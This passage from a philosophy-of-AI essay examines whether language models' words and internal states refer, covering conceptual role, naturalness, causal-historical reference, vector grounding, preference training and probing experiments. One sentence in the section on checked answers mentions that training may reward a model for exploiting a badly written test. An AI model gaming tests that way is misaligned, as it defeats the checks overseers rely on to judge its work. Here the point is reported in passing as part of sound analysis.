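| high, high | high | true and true: true | false or false: false |

A conceptual role theorist can answer the second problem by appealing to acceptance, which a truth table leaves out. Harman's rules are about what a thinker infers from what they already accept. Someone who accepts "the bridge is open and the road is clear" will set off across the bridge, while someone who accepts the same sentence with "or" may want to check first. If a system acts on the sentences it marks with high voltage, it accepts those sentences, so high voltage means "true" and the gate computes "and".

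The objection about the blanks is harder to answer, because the rules for "and" cannot turn meaningless states into meaningful ones. But the gate example does not show that a model's states are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for that separately, on the grounds that models lack the necessary intentions and beliefs. Block can also reply that he never expected one rule to supply all the meaning, since "Felix is a cat" gets its role from the rest of the network. But Newman showed that a whole network has the same problem.

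### Whether nature narrows the choice

Lewis's own solution restricts what words can refer to. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, like one containing Napoleon, the moon, a teapot and the number 7. A few, such as gold or electrons, have boundaries that reflect real similarities and differences. Lewis holds that these natural collections are better candidates for reference. The right interpretation best balances making people's overall theory true with giving their words natural referents.

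On this view, naturalness comes in degrees. The properties of fundamental physics are the most natural, and others are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. The definition of a cat would be very long, but the definition of an arbitrary jumble would be much longer. People can still refer to a jumble if they make a special effort, as Lewis does with an object made up of some coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe.

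This is close to the "importance" that Newman found absurd. Rudolf Carnap tried something similar in 1928, when he proposed treating the difference between natural and arbitrary relations as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman against Carnap, since that difference is hardly a matter of logic. Lewis thinks it is a fact about the world that physicists try to discover, not a matter of logic, and Putnam's objection that the idea is "spooky" didn't persuade him otherwise.

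If Lewis is right, a language model's states cannot be about a jumble of things just because the jumble has the right structure. But naturalness does not help to choose between two equally natural subjects with the same structure, such as the four seasons and the four compass directions. Two natural subjects are less likely to share a structure the larger it is. Thousands of concepts with uneven relations among them may well have only one good match in nature, while four concepts related in a ring have many. Lewis's principle also works less well for Piantadosi and Hill's favourite example, the postage stamp, because what counts as a stamp depends on what people do with it.

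### Causes, cameras and turning right

Another reply is that conceptual roles are causal, not merely formal. One state has to cause another, and would have caused something else if it had been different. This requirement excludes a heap of gravel in which somebody picks out stones, after the fact, to match the steps of a program, so it helps to show that a model really has a certain structure. But it doesn't show what the structure is about, because causal relations inside the model are part of the pattern that needs interpreting.

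A defender could also require the matching relations in the world to be causal or lawlike. *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (Yudell 2010) examines a proposal to strengthen structural descriptions with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", and argues that this works only if one also restricts which relations count, which the proposal's supporters hoped to avoid. Newman's own remedy was to drop the claim that we know only structure, and to allow that we directly know one relation between events, that of being causally next to each other.

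His remedy suggests that a long-arm role has to connect some of the model's relations to the world, as well as some of its states. A few connections can then fix what many states refer to. Suppose the model with four states gets a camera, and one state becomes active only when the camera faces the sunrise. That connects one state to east, but someone could still match the others to Napoleon, a teapot and 7 by choosing odd relations. Now suppose the model is in a robot, and whenever the robot makes a quarter turn to the right, the active state changes to the one "clockwise from" it. This connects the relation itself to something in the world, so the remaining states have to stand for south, west and north.

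For a current chatbot, images can supply both sorts of connection, since a photograph of a cup on a table shows both the cup and that it is on the table. Tools can too, when their results depend on the world. Human ratings supply a much weaker connection, because they carry more information about the answer than about its subject. None of these removes every ambiguity. A state that responds to photographs of cats might be about cats, the way cats look, or a pattern of pixels, since all three are links in the same causal chain. But cherries are not part of that chain, which is a reason to reject the interpretation that the state is about cherries.

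### Matching language to perception

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks that a model can learn what words refer to from text alone. He imagines a radio that listens to talk shows and has a one-pixel camera. It learns how colour words relate to each other from the talk, and how colours relate to each other from the camera. If the two sets of relations have the same structure, the radio can match the words to the colours without being told any of the pairs. Søgaard makes an exception for colours evenly spaced on a sphere, because the words could then be matched to them in more than one way.

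The exception needs to cover any symmetry, even when the spacing is uneven. If swapping red with green and leaving yellow and blue alone preserved all the distances, the radio would not be enough to distinguish "red" from "green". An asymmetric structure is easier to match, and the earlier work on translating between two models' vectors suggests that real structures are often asymmetric enough to match.

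*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) applies the idea to Bender and Koller's box of photographs. If word vectors and image vectors had similar structures, a simple mapping between them would be enough to establish reference, and Bender and Koller would be wrong to think that a learner needs linked pairs of words and pictures.

Newman's objection does not make such matches trivial. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) reply that it applies when one may choose any relation, but not when one specifies the relation on both sides beforehand. They compared language models' vectors for words with scans of people's brains as they read or heard the same words. The right word was among the ten closest to a given scan up to about 25% of the time. For a text of 1,291 different words, chance would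 give less than 1%, and the older fastText method gave about 6%. The test could easily have failed, so the match is a real finding. But they learned the mapping from about 950 pairs of words and scans, and the scans recorded responses to words, not to the things the words are about.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, objects that a real match between a model's internal relations and the world is not enough for representation. The match might be a coincidence, or it might exist only because the model matches something else that explains its behaviour. For example, vectors for colour words could reflect how people use those words, and resemble the colours only because usage does. Williams thinks a match can give states their content if the system exploits it to succeed at some task. He argues that a text-only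 model might do this, but that its tasks pose a difficulty because they seem to involve only text.

The radio has a camera and matches the two structures itself, but a text-only model has no second structure to match with the first. If a researcher computes the mapping, then on Quigley and Maynard's view it belongs to the measuring equipment, and showing that the model implements the same interpretation takes evidence from the model's own mechanisms. Søgaard's argument therefore supports a narrower claim than he wants, which is that a system that already has perception may need very little help to connect its words to what it perceives. The radio can use the structure to work out which word goes with which colour, but it relies on the camera for any connection to colours.

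### Brains have the same problem

A brain has no direct contact with cats either. It receives electrical signals from the eyes and ears, and one could match its states to cherries as easily as a model's. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection threatens every causal theory of perception, not just Russell's. Since people do think about cats, an argument that rules out content in anything with an internal structure must contain a mistake.

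This is a good reply to anyone who uses Newman or Putnam to show that models in particular mean nothing, but it doesn't show that models have whatever connects human thoughts to cats. That connection may involve eyes and hands, or growing up among people who talk about cats, and a given model may have some of these connections or none.

What people's words refer to is also sometimes indeterminate. Lewis mentions Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Einstein's theory has two quantities that fit Newton's use of the word about equally well, and nothing Newton said or did favours one of them. Lewis accepts this sort of indeterminacy because the candidates have so much in common. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether a model's "cat" refers to cats or to the visible parts of cats. That would be no reason to deny that the word refers, but it would be a reason if the candidates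 were as different as cats and cherries.

### What a conceptual role theory has to add

Internal relations alone do not fix what every state is about. Adding Brandom's norms would not change this, because the rule that one ought to infer "animal" from "tiger" is just as easy to follow if both words are about fruit. His theory also needs Sellars's moves into language from perception and out of language into action.

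Mathematics is the main exception. Putnam's swap changes which objects words refer to, so it doesn't affect "and" and "every", which don't refer to objects. With numbers, it may not matter which objects serve as 2 and 3, as long as they stand in the right relations. A system that reasons correctly about even numbers could therefore have the concept of an even number without any connection to the world, provided that it accepts its conclusions and does not just print them.

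For words like "tiger" and "coconut", a long-arm theory survives if the system is actually connected to things and to some of the relations between them. A two-factor theory also survives, because it never relied on internal roles to fix reference. Piantadosi and Hill can still claim that a text-only model has part of the human concept of a coconut, but adding more relations of the same kind cannot make that concept refer to coconuts. However, the text came from people who had seen coconuts, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it.

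## Whether a model's words refer through their history of use

People can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to him without having met him, even if they could not say anything about him that isn't also true of other Greek philosophers. Since the 1970s many philosophers of language have concluded that reference requires neither perception of the object nor much knowledge of it. On this view, called externalism, what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, especially how other people have used the word. If externalists are right, a language model's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the model has never perceived one and has only a poor grasp of what they are.

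### Chains of speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen use an example to explain what is wrong with an older theory, which held that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. The only sentence that Luke, a student, has ever read about Peano is "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The older theory implies that he says something true about Gödel, the only person who fits his belief.

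Luke doesn't even need a true belief about what people called Peano. Suppose their contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel", and the two men only later got the names we use. Luke's message would still be about Peano.

Saul Kripke proposed that names reach us through chains of speakers. Someone first attaches a name to a person, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and others pick the name up and pass it on until it reaches Luke. This picture is simplified, and what a name refers to can change along the chain. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding.

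Hilary Putnam added that speakers divide the work of fixing reference. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is still false. Their word "beech" refers to beeches partly because they rely on people who know about trees to settle which trees are beeches.

### Ants, Luke and a language model

Suppose some ants happen to walk in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything, but if Luke writes the same sentence in a message, he has said something definite. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's message. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. A model trained on the same sentence also got the name from those people.

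They conclude that the usual argument from form to meaninglessness leaves out the fact that a model's training data are strings "with particular histories of referential use". A word's history can fix what it refers to even if the user has no access to that history. Luke, for example, would get the history of his own word wrong, since he thinks it leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

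This is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They argue that a system trained on form cannot learn how words relate to what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may have that relation, whether or not the model has learned anything about it. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

On this view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether models do, but they think the ordinary way chatbots converse counts in favour. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano, and they expect most people to accept that he refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that someone can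 refer without perceiving anything outside the chamber. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and apparently wants to get out, and readers may accept him as a fellow speaker for those reasons.

The theory works best for names and for words like "water" and "elm", the cases that Koch defends in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* using Kripke's principles. It works less well for "I", because the word's history doesn't lead back to any one person. At most, that history supplies the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and applying the rule to a chatbot requires deciding whether anyone is speaking.

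### The main source of the information

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) drops the requirement that the system belong to a community or have any attitudes. They think that philosophers modelled reference too closely on human psychology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote their alternative, which is that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. For example, a file labelled "Peano" might record that he was an Italian mathematician, among other things. The file is about Peano if most of this information reached the system because of him, even if some of it is wrong.

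This principle and Kripke's chain can imply different referents for the same name. Luke's file has one entry, and arguably that entry exists because of Gödel's proof, which somebody credited to the wrong man. A large model has many entries about Peano, so the two accounts will usually imply the same referent.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. Cappelen and Dever's principle then implies that if a famous boxer is the main source of what the model has learned about the name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The objection assumes that a model can keep only one file for each spelling. People keep separate files for two friends with the same name, and a model may do something similar if it processes the name differently in a boxing report and a bank letter.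 But the bank's customer may appear only in the prompt, and the principle covers only information from training, so Cappelen and Dever would have to extend it.

They also object that everything has causes, but not everything represents its causes. A foot causes a footprint, but that alone does not make the footprint a statement about the foot. This is a good objection, and anyone whose theory relies on causes has to explain what else representation requires.

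### Bats, boots and red glasses

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But they deny that a name's history of use can secure reference without the speaker's intentions, and they quote Kripke in support. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not have this intention.

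The aardvark example shows that a contrary intention can break a chain, but not that a chain breaks when there is no intention. A photocopier has no intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that its copies usually keep their meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen add that any intention Kripke requires must be minimal, since young children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether models have such an intention.

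Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument has two premises:

1. The literal meaning of words on a particular occasion depends on the intentions of whoever produces them.
2. Language models do not have the required intentions.

It follows that a model's output has no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases like Sita's bat, where her intention settled which kind of bat she meant. Another example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, so there are four readings. Most people will probably take Maya to be wearing her own. But if Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, it becomes natural to think that Sita was wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model printed these sentences with no intention behind them, there would be no fact about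 what it had said.

Intentions can also settle which variety of English someone is speaking. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Speakers aren't completely free to choose, however. For example, Sita cannot properly use the British sense among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand it.

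These examples show that intentions often select one of the meanings a sentence already has, but not that a sentence has no meaning without an intention. A linguistics teacher might write "A bat is stuck in the window" on the board to illustrate ambiguity. The teacher isn't reporting anything about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but the sentence still has both meanings in English. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes the meaning that words get from their producers' beliefs and intentions from the meaning they get from the language they belong to. Human language has both, and Pepp argues that a model's output has only the second. If so, the sentence about the glasses could be meaningful even if nothing selects one of its four readings.

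Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. They conclude that even the standing meanings of words depend on people's attitudes, and that a speaker has to connect to one set of conventions rather than another. The teacher does this by intending to write English. This leaves the original dispute unresolved, because Mandelkern and Linzen think it may be enough for words to come from people who made that connection.

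Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how a model's output could seem meaningful without being so. They say that readers in effect pretend a competent speaker wrote it, and they call the result "ersatz" meaning. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. But this doesn't explain why the pretence works so well. Someone who read ants' trails in the same way would learn nothing about bats. The model's answer is useful because it depends on what earlier writers wrote about the animal, and the historical theory relies on this sort of connection.

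### Whether models lack the required intentions

For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, someone who understands both senses of "bat" has two concepts, and they intend the animal sense if a thought containing the animal concept leads them to speak. This standard does not require a model to plan its words consciously. It is reasonable, and it makes the second premise a claim about what happens inside a model.

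One of their reasons for the premise is that "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only before the first layer. A toy example with invented numbers shows what happens next. Let "bat" start as (1, 1), where the first number stands for animals and the second for sport. Suppose attention gives a weight of 0.4 to one earlier word, which contributes (2, 0) if it is "squeaking" and (0, 2) if it is "wicket":

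after "squeaking": (1, 1) + 0.4 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 1)

after "wicket": (1, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 2) = (1, 1.8)

Real vectors have far more entries, few of which can be interpreted so neatly, but these vectors also change with context. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that pretraining favors vectors that reflect context.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are partly right about their example, "A bat is stuck in the window". Chatbots generally process text from left to right, so a token's vector can't reflect the words after it. If the text begins with this sentence, only "A" comes before "bat", and it doesn't separate the two senses, so any difference has to appear in the vectors for later words. In a conversation there is usually earlier text, and then the vector for "bat" can differ between the senses as soon as the word appears.

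They also point out that tokens are often not meaningful units, and that researchers have trained the same kind of network on proteins and brain scans. Neither point is very strong. Letters aren't meaningful units either, but people read words made of them. The fact that a network could have learned about proteins is also weak evidence about what it learned from English.

Their point about randomness is better. Chatbots usually pick each token partly by chance, and each choice affects the next. A model asked whether a medicine is safe might happen to start with "Yes" and then continue in a way that fits. That answer came from a chance draw, so it is poor evidence that the model had a thought and expressed it. The point doesn't apply to answers that stay the same however often one asks.

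The remaining reason for the second premise is that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways. A model may have two states where Sita has two concepts, and the right state may lead to the right words, but something still has to make one of those states about flying mammals.

### Libraries and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A library passes on what people wrote, and its books mean something although the library itself has no beliefs. They call the view that models are like libraries bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's output can have only derived meaning, like the text of a photocopy. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has defended a similar view of language models as a "cultural technology".

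A photocopy inherits whole sentences with their meaning, but a model produces new sentences, so something else must explain why their words mean something in combination. Grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's sentences inherit meaning because the model is sensitive to intelligibility, where a string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Their rough test for this sensitivity is that a model trained on intelligible text produces mostly intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

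New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for them and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, it can't have inherited that reference from the training data, where nobody had used the name for him.

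Perhaps some person's intentions supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find problems with each:

- Human raters may have shaped the model's answers, but an unrated model could probably do the task well enough too.
- The model's creators may have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures. But then the same model would refer if one team built it as a chatbot and not if another built it to measure how probable sentences are.
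- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the model described. But a program that produces random prompts could have produced this one by chance.
- The reader may supply the reference by interpreting the text. But a reader can also interpret marks that the wind has made in sand.

Cappelen and Dever offer a more careful version of the last proposal, which ties the meaning of a model's output to the knowledge readers could gain by interpreting it. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog is not speaking English.

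*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models are connected to human chains of communication, but holds that their output can still be true or false. Its subtitle points to the intentions behind a model's design. Any view that appeals to such intentions has to answer the objection about the two teams. That objection is not decisive, because someone could accept that what a device's output means depends on what the device is for. For example, a dial built as a clock and an identical dial built as an ornament may well differ in what their output means.

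If a model has beliefs, desires and intentions, it could have intended the new name to refer to Robespierre, and then the name's reference is no harder to explain than if a person had coined it. Lederman and Mahowald think the example is some evidence that models do have these states, on theories that ascribe such states to anything whose behaviour the states explain well. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new name doesn't refer.

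The example is not clear-cut, because Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon all sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day in July 1794. The description fits Robespierre best, but if the name refers to him in particular and not just to whoever fits best, something in the model must have connected the story to him. Researchers could look for such a connection, and finding one would be better evidence that the name refers to Robespierre than the story is.

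### A language with the same sentences

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Lederman and Mahowald with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but whose words mean very different things. Suppose that speakers of English* had written text with exactly the same statistical patterns as English text. A model trained on that text would plausibly have learned the same weights and given the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model is sensitive only to non-semantic patterns that stand in for intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

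This example does not refute Lederman and Mahowald's proposal, which relies on the text being intelligible. A string counts as intelligible if someone could understand it as English, whatever its author meant. If the English* text consists of the same strings, they are just as intelligible as before, even though the text's meaning has changed.

The argument would also rule out cases that Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept. A photocopier makes the same marks from an English page as from an identical English* page, and each copy keeps the meaning of its original. People on Earth and Twin Earth can reason in exactly the same way about "water" and still refer to different liquids. An externalist expects identical systems with different histories to differ in reference, so the identical weights are compatible with such a difference.

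English* would also have to be a strange language. If its speakers used "cat" for boats but kept the meanings of their other words, they would not write that cats purr, so their text would differ from English text. To write all the same sentences, they would have to reinterpret the whole vocabulary together, as in Putnam's swap of cats and cherries. The example does show that one cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether its words belong to English or English*, and would have to find out who wrote the text.

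### The vector grounding problem

A theory about the history of words explains at most why a model's output refers, not how a vector inside the model could be about anything. A photocopier's output can refer although nothing inside the photocopier does. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the question about vectors the vector grounding problem, which is Harnad's symbol grounding problem applied to systems that compute with vectors.

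"Grounding" has had several meanings in this debate, and they separate five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds or movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The concept that the other person in a conversation is using |
| Epistemic | Information about dogs in a database or other store of knowledge |

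They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect representations to one another without explaining how any of them refers to the world. They extend this criticism to Harnad's own solution, since a stored image of a dog also needs something to make it about dogs. Logical words such as "and" are an exception, because relations to other words may be all they need.

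They take their answer from theories that explain content by selection. A state represents something if it meets three conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing.
2. The system uses it because it carries that information.
3. It has the function of carrying the information, because past selection or learning kept it for doing so.

The third condition borrows an idea from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges. Having a function also makes mistakes possible. When an optical illusion makes one of these cells fire and there is no edge, the cell misrepresents what is there.

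Models easily meet the first condition. Their training text carries information about the world because people who interact with the world wrote it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

The third condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in pretraining is to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model's states can acquire further functions if they are useful because they track the world. Writers can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this happens only in limited domains. One of their examples is a network trained on written records of a board game, which learned to track the board.

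They are more confident about training on people's preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Training makes the chosen answers more likely and so reinforces the internal states that helped produce them. If those states helped because they carried information about the facts, carrying that information becomes their function.

### What ratings and checked answers add

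One common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here w is the answer the judge preferred and l is the one the judge rejected. p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is that probability before this training. β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

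The formula has no term for the facts. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the tower's location affects training only because the judge knows it. Training favours states that help the model to please judges, and these states track the truth only as far as the judges do. If every judge believed a popular myth about lightning, training would favour repeating the myth. It would then be hard to say whether the model's states have the function of tracking lightning or of tracking what judges think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem by assuming that the judges consider only accuracy and assess it correctly. Real judges may also respond to tone, length and confidence.

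Tasks that a computer can check reduce this dependence on opinion. If training rewards a model when its code passes a test, success depends on what the code does when it runs rather than on a rater's approval. By the same reasoning about selection, the model's states can acquire the function of tracking what programs do. But these tasks mostly concern programs and numbers, so they add little to a model's connection with tigers or coconuts. Training may also reward a model for exploiting a badly written test.

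Some critics doubt that human feedback could matter so much. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models trained without it also seem to produce meaningful text. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is, since very simple animals can have such states. The words of a model trained without feedback could also refer through their history of use, even if few of its internal states represent anything.

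If representation depends on selection, two networks with identical weights can differ in whether they represent anything. Suppose a network's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that none of its states would represent anything, because they were not selected, although a little further training could start to change that.

They also conclude that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't help its words refer if nobody trains the model on the results of the robot's actions, whereas training it to succeed at physical tasks can. This is plausible, but their doubts about CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, are less convincing. They see no clear pressure on CLIP to track the world beyond what the matching task requires. But tracking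 dogs helps a model match pictures of dogs with captions about them, just as tracking a situation helps it predict text about that situation. If training on prediction can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, it is hard to see why training on matching cannot.

### History together with conceptual role

Block's two-factor theory needs something outside the thinker to fix reference, and a word's history could fix it. A model's "coconut" would refer to coconuts because of the people who wrote about them, and the relations among the model's internal states would supply the other part of the meaning. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, combines the two in a similar way. A causal chain may explain why "Paris" is still connected to a city, but it does not explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee argues that this requires training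 to turn the patterns in people's use of the name into relations among the model's vectors. The resulting reference is derived from human practice, and Rhee does not claim that models refer as people do.

The conceptual role and historical accounts conflict when someone treats either as a complete theory of meaning. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that picks single words at random from human text. When it produces "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet but has no conceptual role in the program. Piantadosi and Hill's "aphid-sized accordion" is a difficulty for the historical account, because no chain of speakers leads back to such an object. A historical theory has to explain the phrase through the histories of its parts and how they combine.

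The internal role of a model's word and its history of use can also favor different referents. Suppose a model has learned to reason with "Peano" in all the ways that would be right for Gödel. If only internal role mattered, the word would seem to refer to Gödel, but its history makes it refer to Peano. A two-factor theorist can say that the word refers to Peano and that the model treats him as if he were Gödel. We could not detect this confusion from the history alone, because a model that reasoned correctly about Peano could have learned the name from the same text.

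## When an internal state counts as a representation

The history of the name "Peano" may explain why the name refers to Peano when a language model prints it, but that history doesn't show whether anything inside the model represents him. To find that out, researchers need a standard for what counts as a representation and experiments that a model could fail.

The standard for counting an internal state as a representation has to be stricter than the usual one in machine learning, where people often call any internal state a "representation". In that sense every network has representations, even one with random weights.

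### Three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. An internal state represents a feature if:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. The state can misrepresent the feature.

Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. They resemble Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection-based conditions, but Harding specifies a task instead of asking how a state acquired its function.

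The first condition has a standard measure, called mutual information. For a feature Z and an internal state h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the feature before looking at the state, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If "bat" is equally likely to mean the animal or the sports equipment, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If knowing the state reduces it to 0.2 bits on average, the state carries 0.8 bits of information about which meaning is intended.

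Almost anything carries some information about almost anything else. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People use the map to find streets, not to learn about ink, so it represents only the streets.

A neural network can also meet the first condition without the second. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a network to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Before training, its weights were random and 93% of its top suggestions were illegal. Yet a simple classifier using the network's internal states correctly identified squares as black, white or empty about 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "empty". Random weights scramble the list of moves without erasing it, so some information about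 the board survives, but the untrained network does nothing useful with it.

The third condition lets researchers explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT, after being trained to judge grammar, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

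The possibility of error also helps settle what a state is about. Suppose dogs usually activate a state, but a fox at dusk sometimes does too. If the state were about whatever activates it, it would mean "dog or fox at dusk" and could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren argue that a state's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. If those parts respond in ways that suit dogs, the fox has caused an error.

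Yetman leaves out the third condition and requires instead that the state enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. He points out that misrepresentation need not cause failure, since a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that is right only about highways as with a perfect one. This is true, but Harding's condition requires only that error be possible, and the map is still wrong about the side streets.

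### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a model's internal states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

score = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Suppose researchers want the probe to predict whether "bat" means the animal. If the internal state is h = (2, −1) and the probe has weights w = (1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that "bat" means the animal. To train the probe, researchers run the language model on many texts, record its internal states and label each state "animal" or "sport". An algorithm then adjusts w and b until the probe predicts the labels well, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the researchers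 test the probe on texts that weren't used to train it.

A nonlinear probe has at least one extra layer between the state and the answer. It can read more complicated codes, but it can also do more of the computation itself. A list of Othello moves determines the board, so a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and calculate the board from the moves. Its accuracy would then not show that the network had learned the game.

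Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this problem. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the random tags. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

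| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a layer to the probe barely improved its accuracy on parts of speech but made it much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer of the model seems more informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. A probe may do well on the first layer partly because the word is easy to identify from that layer.

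Control tasks have a weakness too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best system for the control task memorises a list, which is a different skill from working out parts of speech in context. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still takes high selectivity to show that a model "genuinely encodes" the feature. This conclusion is too strong because a probe might be bad at memorising random tags but good at working out the real feature for itself. Selectivity also doesn't measure whether the model uses the information.

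### Changing the state

To test for use, researchers change the internal state while the model is running and see what happens to its output. With a linear probe, they can add a multiple of the probe's weights:

h′ = h + αw

In the toy example, α = −2 changes h from (2, −1) to (0, −2). The score falls to −1.5 and the probability that "bat" means the animal falls to 0.18. The edit was designed to change the probe's answer, so these drops prove nothing by themselves. The test is whether the language model now continues with "its handle" instead of "its wings".

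Harding distinguishes edits that remove information from edits that replace it. Either kind should leave other information intact and change the output as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move closer together. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were", the edit has probably disturbed something else. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about number impaired a model's ability to match verbs to their subjects.

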